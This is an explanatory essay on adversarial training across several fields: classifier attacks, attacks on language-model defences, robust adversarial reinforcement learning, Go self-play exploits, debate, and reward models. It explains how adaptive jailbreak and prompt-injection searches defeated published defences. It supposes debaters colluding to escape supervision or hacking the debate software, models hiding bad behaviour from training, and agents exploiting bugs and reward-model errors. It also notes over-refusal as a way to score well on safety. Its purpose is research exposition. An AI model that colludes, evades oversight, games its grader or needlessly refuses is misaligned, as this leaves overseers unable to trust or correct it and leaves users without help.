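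More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74 per cent accuracy on attacked pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories that is one of the easiest tests in the field. They did this by training on 300 million artificially generated images. They predicted from the way accuracy rose with model size and data that it would level off near 90 per cent, which was also their estimate of human accuracy. Reaching that level with existing methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

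### Attacks on language-model defences

The same problem arises with language models, where the attacker writes text instead of altering pixels. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to produce something harmful that its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material the model will read for the user, such as an email, hoping the model will follow them.

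*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against these attacks. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but many had used a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose search with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. In one version, a language model proposed attack texts and was trained on scores for how well each one worked. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

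Several of the defences used a form of adversarial training. MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore planted instructions, had let through 2 per cent of attacks on a fixed test, but the adapted search succeeded against it 96 per cent of the time. The search succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues compared this with the early work on images, where training against attacks prepared in advance gave little protection against new ones. Only searching for fresh attacks during training had produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack the search covered.

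Data Sentinel, a system for detecting planted instructions, was trained with a minimax objective, but the adapted attack still got past it in every case.

Text makes the inner search much harder. An image attack can move each pixel slightly along a gradient, within narrow limits. Text has no equally natural small changes, and replacing one word can alter a model's response unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues found gradient methods unreliable for text and generally recommended searches that work directly on the words. On a selection of the tests, an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants in a competition with over 500 entrants collectively succeeded every time. A developer who trains against the automated search therefore faces a weaker opponent than real human attackers.

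### Where the model stands in the formula

In Mądry and colleagues' objective, the attacker chooses δ and the developer, as the defender, chooses θ. The developer uses training to look for parameters that give a low loss. The classifier is what those parameters produce, so by construction it is the defender's move, like the car's speed setting in the game against the wind.

People also often describe the classifier as a player. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that adversarial training can be interpreted as learning to play an adversarial game. This description doesn't change the mathematics. As a player, the classifier has a payoff equal to the developer's loss with the sign reversed, so by definition it does well exactly when the developer does. A formula for a model with aims of its own would need a further objective, separate from L, and some account of how the model acts on it, and this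 formula has no place for either.

That is a reasonable simplification for a program that reads digits. The program only outputs one of ten labels, and there is no need to attribute a goal to the network when it labels an altered 3 as a 7.

One strength of adversarial training is that it can correct wrong answers whatever their cause. If an unwanted aim led to wrong answers on pictures the search tried, the loss would rise and training would correct them, even though the formula has no term for the model's aims. But the formula gives the same loss to any two sets of parameters with identical outputs on all the training pictures and all the allowed changes to them, however differently they behave on everything else. For an ordinary classifier, those differences are mistakes that an outside attacker could find. If a model did have aims of its own, it might behave well on everything the search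 tried and badly elsewhere. Researchers have since used adversarial training against hidden bad behaviour of this kind, but one difficulty is that the behaviour may depend on inputs that no adversary can construct.

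## Robust adversarial reinforcement learning: an opponent that stands for an uncertain world

Developers usually train a robot's controller in a simulator, because learning by trial and error on a real machine is slow and breaks things. But the simulator's physics are never quite right. The real floor may be more slippery or the robot's load heavier, and a robot that walked well in simulation may then fall over. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained controllers against a second learned program that pushes on the robot. RARL uses the same minimax idea as adversarial training of classifiers, but its adversary stands for everything the simulator gets wrong rather than for an outside attacker.

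### Errors as forces

One way to prepare a robot for an unfamiliar floor is to vary the friction during training, along with mass and every other property that might differ. Pinto and colleagues thought it was impossible to list them all. They started from an observation in control engineering that an error in a model acts like an extra force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the extra friction acts like a push against the robot's feet. A robot that has learned to withstand such pushes might therefore cope with a rougher floor, even if nobody varied the friction during training.

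Most random pushes do little harm, so robust adversarial reinforcement learning trains an adversary to find the harmful ones. The controller is called the protagonist. At each time step, both players observe the state, such as the positions and speeds of the robot's joints. The protagonist chooses motor forces and the adversary chooses a push. The simulator then computes the next state and a reward r, for example for moving forward. The protagonist receives r and the adversary receives −r.

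This is a two-player zero-sum Markov game, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the two actions. The protagonist's problem is to

maximise over μ [ the minimum over ν of R(μ, ν) ]

Here μ is the protagonist's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, ν is the adversary's policy, and R is the protagonist's average total reward over a run. Solving the game exactly would take far too much computation, so the training program alternates:

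1. It holds the adversary's policy fixed, runs the simulator many times and adjusts the protagonist's policy to raise R.
2. It holds the protagonist's policy fixed, runs the simulator again and adjusts the adversary's policy to lower R.

The adversary has to keep learning because the protagonist could otherwise adapt to one opponent's behavior. Developers deploy only the protagonist, though an adversary can also help test it.

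### Results on five simulated tasks

The simplest task was balancing a pole on a moving cart. In the others, a simulated body had to move forward: a two-legged "cheetah", a three-part swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. The adversary pushed on points the researchers chose, such as the walker's feet. RARL trained both players with TRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the baseline was TRPO with no adversary. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task from different random starting points.

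With nobody pushing, the best policy from each method scored as follows:

| Task | Baseline | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 1000 | 1000 |
| Cheetah | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker | 5418 | 5854 |

On average over the 50 policies, RARL did better than the baseline on all four movement tasks. Its best swimmer and hopper policies were slightly worse than the baseline's, so its advantage on those two tasks must have come from having fewer poor runs.

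The more important test changed the physics after training. When the friction differed from its training value, the baseline's rewards fell sharply and RARL's fell less. RARL also performed better when the mass changed. When the researchers varied both properties together for the hopper and the cheetah, RARL scored higher in most combinations. The adversary had only applied forces, so these results support the idea that forces can stand in for other errors. But the tests changed only one or two properties at a time in the same simulator, and a real floor differs from a simulated one in many more ways.

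### Nature as the adversary

When the cart was still and the pole already leaned, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, it pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up more to keep the pole from falling. Pushing the other way would have done less harm, because the protagonist could have slowed down.

The adversary is trained to make the agent fail, but the real conditions it stands for, such as a slippery floor, have no more aims than the wind in the payoff table. Pinto and colleagues took their formulation from H-infinity control, a branch of engineering that treats nature as an opponent and designs controllers for the worst disturbance within some limit. The adversary's purpose is to ensure that training includes enough hard conditions.

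Ordinary training can miss these conditions because they are rare. Suppose a policy scores 100 in 95 runs out of 100 and 0 in the other five. Its average of 95 looks good, but its average over the worst five runs is 0. Pinto and colleagues wanted to improve the average over the worst runs. Giving the adversary more force makes training concentrate on a smaller and worse fraction of runs, and giving it no force results in ordinary reinforcement learning. Designers can therefore use the force limit to set how cautious they want the robot to be.

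Engineers still describe the method in these terms. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025), which applies RARL to small unmanned aircraft, refers to "treating uncertainties as adversarial entities".

### Why too strong an adversary teaches nothing

Reinforcement learning needs some actions to earn more reward than others. If the adversary can knock the robot over no matter what the robot does, every action earns the same low reward, and training has no basis for favoring one over another. Pinto and colleagues acknowledged that very large forces made learning unstable.

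Huang, Xu and colleagues saw this happen in a simulated motorway merge (*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, 2022). The protagonist drove a car up a ramp, and the adversary controlled how aggressively another car accelerated. After about 20 rounds of training, the adversary had learned to block the main lane before the protagonist could enter it. The protagonist learned only to drive into the end of the ramp.

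They gave the adversary a different objective:

α × (minus the protagonist's reward) + (1 − α) × (the best reward anyone could earn in these conditions)

To estimate the best possible reward, they trained a third agent in the same conditions. With α at 1 this is ordinary RARL. With α at one half, the adversary looks for the largest gap between what is possible and what the protagonist manages. Suppose it can choose between three winds:

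| | Breeze | Gale | Hurricane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible reward | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Protagonist's reward | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Gap | 1 | 5 | 0 |

An ordinary RARL adversary picks conditions too harsh for the protagonist to learn anything from, such as a hurricane. The modified adversary picks conditions the protagonist can still learn from, such as a gale, and moves on to others as the protagonist improves.

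In the merging task, the modified adversary left the protagonist a way to merge. The protagonist learned to enter the main lane and move straight across to the next one, and it coped with a wide range of aggressiveness in the other car. Huang and colleagues also trained a simulated moon lander whose commands took effect after a delay chosen by the adversary. Landers trained with α at 0.4 and 0.5 were the most robust. Those trained at 0.6 and above were too cautious, and those trained at 0 weren't robust.

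### Rewarding restraint

A simpler approach is to reward the adversary for limiting its disturbances. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car to keep or change lanes while an adversary disturbed its steering and acceleration by up to 20 per cent of their maximum. In the zero-sum game, the largest disturbance was almost always the adversary's best choice. This made some protagonists drive too cautiously, while others never recovered from early failures. The adversary also became predictable, so protagonists learned to handle maximum disturbances and did badly on others.

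The researchers gave the adversary a fixed bonus whenever its disturbance stayed below the maximum. Early in training, the car fails under weak and strong disturbances alike, so the adversary scores best by using weak ones and collecting the bonus. As the car improves, weak disturbances no longer make it fail, so the adversary has to give up some of the bonus to use strong ones.

Ma and colleagues tested the bonus with RARL and with fictitious self-play, in which each player trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour instead of the latest version. Only the bonus combined with fictitious self-play made the car reliably safer than ordinary training did, though it drove slightly less efficiently. Most of the adversarial methods were worse than the baseline on both safety and efficiency, even though they are meant to make the car more robust. All the driving was simulated, but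 the conditions included steering limits modelled on a real test vehicle.

### Limiting the adversary's rationality

Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, left the available force alone and made the adversary worse at using it. Their adversary chooses each push with a probability proportional to

exp(−J/α)

where J is the total reward the protagonist can expect after that push. In this formula α is a "temperature" that sets how random the choice is. Suppose a push to the left would leave the protagonist with 4 points and a push to the right with 6. At a temperature of 10, the adversary picks the more damaging left push 55 per cent of the time, which is close to tossing a coin. At 0.5 it picks it 98 per cent of the time.

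Training starts with a high temperature and lowers it, but only as fast as the protagonist can manage while keeping its reward above a threshold. By the end, the adversary is nearly as ruthless as in ordinary RARL. Across 15 simulated control tasks, the methods compared as follows with training against no adversary:

| Method | Performance | Robustness to changed physics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
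| Force limit raised gradually | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| Rationality raised gradually | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The middle row is surprising, since raising the force gradually seems just as sensible. The gradual method did better in a separate test, where a four-legged robot had to cross a maze against a side wind. The rationality method produced a robot that anchored one leg to the ground and walked with the others, even in wind four times as strong as in training. Ordinary RARL failed to solve the maze, while the gradual method sometimes succeeded in the strongest wind.

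### Instability and work up to 2026

Alternating training may not converge even with a sensible force limit. In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Zhang, Hu and Başar studied RARL on one of the simplest problems in control theory, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and the forces, and the cost is quadratic. They reported that even there, alternating updates that greedily improve each player "can easily destabilize the system". They proposed other update rules for this setting and analysed whether those converge. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (2022), Zhai, Luo and colleagues pointed out that when a system is hard to keep stable, it is easier for the adversary to learn to upset it than for the other player to learn to control it.

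The order of moves matters too, as it does in GANs. In practice, a developer fixes the protagonist's policy before it faces real conditions. Huang and colleagues therefore accounted for the adversary's likely response when updating the protagonist. With the same objectives for both players, this made training steadier than simple alternation.

More recent methods mostly regulate the adversary during training. In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained the adversary to maximise the protagonist's cost divided by the squared size of its own pushes. Doubling every push quadruples the denominator, so it raises this ratio only if the cost more than quadruples. They trained 20 controllers with each method and tested them against a constant sideways force. On a double pendulum, where one pole balances on top of another, their controllers fell in 8 per cent of runs at a force of 4, compared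 with at least 54 per cent for those from the main competing methods, including RARL. But on a single pendulum, ordinary RARL did slightly better than their method.

Lee and Lee also trained controllers with random pushes instead of an adversary. On the double pendulum, random pushes worked better than ordinary RARL in most conditions, although the regulated adversary did better still under sideways forces. On the single pendulum, random pushes did worse than RARL under the largest force. A learned opponent is therefore not always worth the extra effort, and a comparison that leaves out random pushes can overstate its usefulness.

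Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, noticed that a simulated walker spent much of its RARL training slumped and barely moving. They reduced the adversary's reward whenever the walker was already close to falling, which discouraged pushes at those moments. Making the adversary push harder instead gave worse results than ignoring the risk of a fall. They also penalised disagreement between the two networks that estimate future reward, because adversarial pushes had made their estimates diverge.

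Their full method had the highest average score on all four tasks they tested against newly trained adversaries, but the evidence is weak because each method had only five runs. On the hopper task, it averaged 190 (standard deviation 191), and ordinary RARL averaged 153 (standard deviation 112). In the same tests, ordinary RARL slightly outscored Reddi and colleagues' method on two of the four tasks, so the large advantage in the earlier comparison may not hold generally.

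### An opponent that cannot wait

In these studies, the designers chose which difficulties were worth preparing for by adjusting the adversary. Because it was their own program, they could weaken it or reward it for holding back, which a defender cannot do with an outside attacker. Training against an easier adversary sometimes produced a more robust robot.

RARL's adversary can time its pushes within a run, but it acts only through the channels its designers gave it. In the merging task, for example, the other car could speed up but not change lanes. The adversary also earns all its reward during training, so it gains nothing by waiting until the robot is deployed. This is a reasonable way to model a hazard without aims, such as a slippery floor. An opponent with its own aims might behave harmlessly for months and then tamper with the robot's sensors, and learning to withstand pushes would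 give the robot little protection against that.

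## Self-play and debate: an opponent made from the system itself

The designers of robust robots spend much of their effort keeping the adversary at a useful strength. Self-play, which trains a system by having it compete against current or earlier copies of itself, does much of this automatically, because the opponent starts out as weak as the learner and improves with it. Programs trained this way play several games better than any human, but some of them also lose to tricks that would not fool an amateur. This matters for debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, because debate would also rely on self-play.

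### From checkers to Go

Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) showed that a computer can learn to play checkers better than the person who programmed it. The learning took 8 to 10 hours of machine time. Samuel gave the program the rules and an incomplete list of board features that might matter, but not how much weight to give each one or even whether it was good or bad. The program adjusted the weights by playing against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed.

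TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed in the early 1990s, used a neural network to estimate the chance of winning from any position. It learned by comparing successive estimates during a game. If the network estimated one side's chance of winning at 60 per cent before a move and 70 per cent after it, training raised the earlier estimate. At the end of the game, training moved the last estimate towards the actual result.

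AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned the board game Go from games against itself, without studying any human games. Its network has two outputs: a probability for each possible next move, and an estimate of who will win. Training repeats three steps:

1. The network plays both sides of a game. Before each move, a search looks ahead through possible continuations, using the network's outputs as a guide, and usually finds a better move than the network would pick alone.
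2. Training adjusts the move probabilities towards the moves that the search preferred.
3. It also adjusts the estimates towards the actual winner, and the improved network then plays the next games.

A learner that loses every game learns very little. Against an equal opponent, it wins about half its games, so training can identify which moves tend to lead to wins. Self-play provides an equal opponent by having the same network play both sides. The developers write one objective, winning, for both sides, and they don't have to choose which player to keep.

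### Going round in circles

A learner can beat its latest copy without making progress. Suppose it plays rock-paper-scissors and always trains to beat its most recent version. If it starts with rock, the next version plays paper, the one after that scissors, and the one after that rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but after three updates the learner is back where it started.

Now suppose the learner keeps a record of every move it has played and plays the best reply to the whole record. After one rock it plays paper. Against a record of one rock and one paper, paper is still best, since it wins half the time and draws the rest. Once the record holds one rock and two papers, scissors does equally well. The learner soon switches to scissors, and later to rock. Runs of the same move tend to get longer, but the share of each move in the record approaches a third.

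Playing each move a third of the time is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call this way of learning fictitious play, and the fictitious self-play that Ma and colleagues used for their simulated car is based on it. The mix of moves over the whole record becomes hard to exploit, but the latest version still plays a single move at a time, and anyone who knows which one can beat it.

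For this reason, some developers train against a pool of past copies or a population of different players. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, trained in such a league. Populations take more computation, though, and one argument against them is that strong players of real games don't need them. Rock-paper-scissors is "non-transitive" because scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, but scissors doesn't beat rock. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, so a strong player who beats another will usually also beat everyone the other player beats.

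### Hide-and-seek

Competition can also lead to strategies that the designers did not know were possible. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of simulated agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek. Each team had one to three agents, and the arena had walls, two ramps and movable boxes. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place. The seekers could not move for the first 40 per cent of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, at each moment, the hiders received 1 point if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers received the opposite. The agents received no reward for using the boxes or ramps.

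The agents went through six stages:

| Games played | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| From early on | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
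| Later still | Hiders lock every box before building |

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Quanta Magazine reported that they had predicted the forts but had not predicted the fifth stage, "box surfing". Surfing was possible because agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator allowed this even when they were not touching the ground. If an agent stood on a box and gripped it, the box moved too.

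Packt Hub, a technology news site, listed other exploits. Seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, and hiders used a quirk in the contact physics to remove ramps from the arena. Before the designers added a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally took a box and kept running. OpenAI wrote that agents quite often find an unintended way to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

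Seekers were rewarded for getting a hider in view, and box surfing achieved that. It broke only the designers' unwritten assumption that seekers would stay on the ground. In that way it resembles the hidden code in CycleGAN's maps, but here the pressure came from an opponent. Once the hiders had locked up the ramps, a seeker could score more by finding any other way in, so competition rewarded the discovery of bugs. The designers were not the target, the reward did not refer to them, and they could see the surfing by watching the games.

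When two sides are evenly matched, a steady score can mean that both are improving or that neither is. Baker and colleagues therefore tracked how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. They also gave the agents five other tasks, such as building a shelter around a cylinder. Agents that had first played hide-and-seek did slightly better than the alternatives on three of the five, but not on shelter-building, although the hiders had built shelters in millions of games.

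### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a player who completely surrounds a group of the opponent's stones removes it from the board. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program to beat it.

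Their attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It had no access to KataGo's parameters, but it could run KataGo's network on any position, and used this to predict KataGo's replies when looking ahead. An untrained attacker would lose every game against the full-strength KataGo, so the researchers started it against early versions from KataGo's training and moved it on to stronger ones as it began to win.

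A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker first learned to get KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead on points under the computer rules in use, and then passed as well. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo's. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

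The researchers repeated the attack on the patched program, and the new attacker learned a different strategy. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won all 1,048 games in which the patched program played without search. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the attacker still won 95.7 per cent of games. Against the unpatched program at 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it won 72 per cent of 50 games.

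The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but human amateurs beat the attacker. This is another rock-paper-scissors cycle, and Czarnecki and colleagues' argument suggests such cycles should be rare at this level of play. People can use the attacker's strategy too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would normally make the game hopeless.

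In theory, idealised versions of self-play reach a Nash equilibrium, where no opponent can exploit the player, but KataGo's self-play did not expose this trap. KataGo trained against copies of itself, and an opponent built from the system matches its strength but is also likely to share its mistakes. For the trap to appear in training, one copy would have had to attack a ring of stones that its own network rated as safe.

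### Patching KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions where the ring trap was under way. A version from the following May won all 50 test games against the original attacker while examining only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further. It used a slightly different ring and won 47 per cent of games against that version of KataGo, which was now examining 4,096 positions per move.

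In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. The first was a nine-round arms race. In each round they trained KataGo on games of which 18 per cent were against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The second was a new Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's own network processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings.

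New attackers got past all three:

| Defended program | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
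| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones to take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture, so it gains nothing. One of the network's inputs marked the moves this rule forbids, so it had the information needed to avoid the mistake.

The defences did help. The separately trained attacker, which won 81 per cent at 512 positions per move, won only 4 per cent at 4,096. Training against a known attack also took little computation. After each round of the arms race, KataGo soon won more than 95 per cent of games at 256 positions per move against the attacker it had just trained on. But the next attacker found another ring that a person would hardly tell apart from the last one. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, which limited how many kinds KataGo could train on.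 Classifiers and language-model defences are also vulnerable to attacks they were not trained on.

Tseng and colleagues thought self-play was a likely cause because the vision transformer failed too. Playing only an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. But they could not tell whether the cause was self-play or a weakness of neural networks in general, and the failures continued after the arms race, even though nearly a fifth of its games were against a real attacker. They suggested methods that maintain a population of strategies but did not test them.

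### Language models against themselves

*The Alignment Waltz* (2025) describes work by Liu and colleagues (2025), who used reinforcement learning to train a single language model as both attacker and defender in a zero-sum game. This keeps producing new attacks as the defender changes, which Nasr and colleagues found that training on attacks prepared in advance fails to do. KataGo's history suggests a limit. If the model doesn't recognise some kind of request as harmful, it may neither attempt that attack as the attacker nor learn to resist it as the defender.

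A zero-sum score can also reward too much caution. A defender scored only on avoiding harmful answers can get a perfect score by refusing every request. *The Alignment Waltz* instead trains two agents towards a shared goal of giving safe responses without refusing needlessly, so both can gain at once. This suits tasks where a score can measure the goal directly. Debate is for questions where nobody can write such a score, and its designers wanted the two sides to compete.

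### AI safety via debate

A person can often tell whether an answer is good without being able to produce it. But some answers are too hard even to check, such as a proof thousands of pages long. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having a second AI system point out the flaws:

1. Two debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one.
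3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides who won. One debater's win is the other's loss.

The developers train the debaters by self-play, and both can be the same network. Neither debater is assigned to lie. After training, the developers can use the debaters' initial answers without running a debate, since the training debates have already shaped how the system answers.

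The debate proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday, and Alice answers Alaska while Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to hear everything about both places, because each debater picks the strongest point against the other's answer. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has admitted that Alaska wasn't the best answer.

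A judge can settle very large questions this way. There are 172 prime numbers up to 1,024. Suppose Alice claims there are 173. She has to state how many are in each half of the range, and her two counts must add up to 173, so at least one is false. Bob points to a false count, Alice splits that half again, and they repeat this until only one number is left after ten rounds. The judge then checks whether that number is prime. A range of about a billion numbers would take 30 rounds.

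With a single exchange, Alice can win honestly if

there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge still agrees with her

This is minimax reasoning again, with Alice looking for the statement that holds up best against Bob's most damaging reply. Irving and colleagues proved that with enough exchanges and perfect play, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They called the result an analogy, since real debaters don't play perfectly and people aren't algorithms.

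Computation limits also matter in the prime-counting example, because Bob wins only if he knows which half is false. If the count is too hard for both debaters, he may be sure that Alice is wrong but unable to find the error. Debate researchers have discussed this since 2020 as the "obfuscated arguments" problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) therefore requires a protocol to give the debater with the correct answer the higher expected payoff even when that debater can use only limited computation. If a protocol meets this condition, self-play should favour the correct side. The proofs apply to questions with a precisely defined checking procedure, which a question about holidays doesn't have.

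### Six pixels of a digit

Irving and colleagues tried the game on MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that they had trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels of ink. The two players could see the whole picture. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing one pixel each. They could not lie about a pixel, but the liar could pick misleading ones. The judge was right this often:

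| | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, no debate | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar can change its answer | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar commits to one wrong answer | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The 88.9 per cent in the last row is impressive because the liar could try each of the nine wrong digits in a separate game and won if any of them worked. Without commitment, the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong digit. Commitment accounted for about half of the gain over random pixels in the 6-pixel game and more than two thirds in the 4-pixel game.

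The lies that worked were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, for example that a 5 was an 8. The researchers thought this was probably because players could reveal only pixels with ink in them. This rule kept an honest player from disproving an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have a line. Small choices in the rules can therefore give a liar an advantage.

The experiment tested the game more than the training method, because it used no debaters trained by self-play. A search program chose the pixels by trying 10,000 continuations per move. The researchers also built a website where people could argue over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. In informal games, they found it extremely difficult to lie once everyone knew how to play.

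Later studies used harder material. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported that debate helps when the experts giving advice are unreliable. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training models to win debates made judges more accurate. This is encouraging because if lying were the easier way to win, judges should do worse as debaters get better. The relationship could still reverse when debaters are far more capable than their judges. Debaters can also exploit the judges who grade them.

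### Whether the debaters stay opposed

Debate works only if each debater exposes the other's errors, and debaters can stop doing so without colluding. Irving and colleagues described a cycle in which both debaters become honest, lose the skill of spotting lies because there are none to spot, and then lose to a copy that starts lying again. This is much like the learner that cycles through rock, paper and scissors. Training against a pool of past opponents can help, though they noted that the first AlphaGo used one and later versions managed without one.

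Shared mistakes are harder to fix. If both debaters are the same network and it has learned something false, neither is likely to challenge it. Copies of KataGo, each trained to win, played each other for years without exposing its weakness with ring-shaped groups of stones.

The debaters could also cooperate with each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, raised this objection in Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, before the debate proposal appeared. He called it "an enormous problem" for any plan to control AI systems by setting them against each other. His example was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players might get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, so the usual analysis has both defecting and getting 1. Yudkowsky doubted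 that two superintelligent systems would settle for that. Researchers had already shown formally how programs could cooperate in this game, and he also pointed to decision theories on which an agent considers that similar agents will reason the same way. On that view, two copies of one system would expect to make the same choice, so they would do better to cooperate and get 3 points each than to defect and get 1.

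Debate's proponents have a good argument that two debaters can't both improve their scores by colluding, because debate is a zero-sum game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if they cooperate than if they both defect, but a zero-sum game has no outcome that both players prefer to another. If Alice wins with probability p, Bob wins with probability 1 − p, so raising one's chance lowers the other's. Playing many debates in a row doesn't change this. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seemed honest, but rejected the idea because the two could then agree on lies that fit together.

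They did see a way for the game to stop being zero-sum. A capable, misaligned debater might break into the software that runs the debate and make both sides win forever. They answered that the other debater could win by reporting the attempt. This answer left them uneasy, because if debate is safe only while both debaters stay honest throughout training, it probably can't correct one that suddenly turns dishonest.

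This reply assumes that the other debater cares mainly about winning. Suppose instead that training has left both copies with the same unintended aim, such as escaping supervision, and that each values a debate win at 1 point and escape at 10. A debater that exposes its partner's lie gets 1 point for certain. If the lie would give both copies a 20 per cent chance of escape, keeping quiet is worth 2.5 points on average, with 0.5 from an even chance of winning the debate and 2 from the chance of escape. The game between the debaters is then no longer zero-sum, even though the developers' scoring still is. Using the same network for both sides keeps them evenly matched, but it also makes them more likely to share such an aim.

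Training pushes against this kind of alliance. It rewards only wins, so when a debater wins by exposing a lie, it becomes more likely to expose lies in future debates. But this works only if debaters at least occasionally expose lies during training, and it doesn't rule out a system that exposes lies in training and stops later.

Irving and colleagues also suggested letting each debater read the other's internal signals, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover. This access could also make cooperation easier, because each debater could check whether the other meant to keep its side of a deal. The digit experiment can't show which effect would be larger, because its players were a search program that picked pixels to win the game and had nothing to gain from an alliance.

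## Reward models: when the learner searches for its grader's mistakes

Developers train most language models using scores from a reward model, a learned model that grades outputs. Unlike an opponent in a debate, which gains by exposing a system's errors, a reward model does not respond to the system it grades. Reward models make mistakes, and a system in training gains whenever it produces an output that its reward model overrates. This happens whether or not anything in the system intends to cheat, so people disagree about whether such training contains an adversary.

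### From human choices to scores

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to any request, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts from these choices:

1. The language model writes two answers to each of many requests, and people pick the better one.
2. Developers train the reward model to predict the choices. It gives the two answers scores r₁ and r₂, and the predicted probability that people prefer the first is 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)). An answer that scores one point more should therefore win 73 per cent of the time.
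3. The language model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

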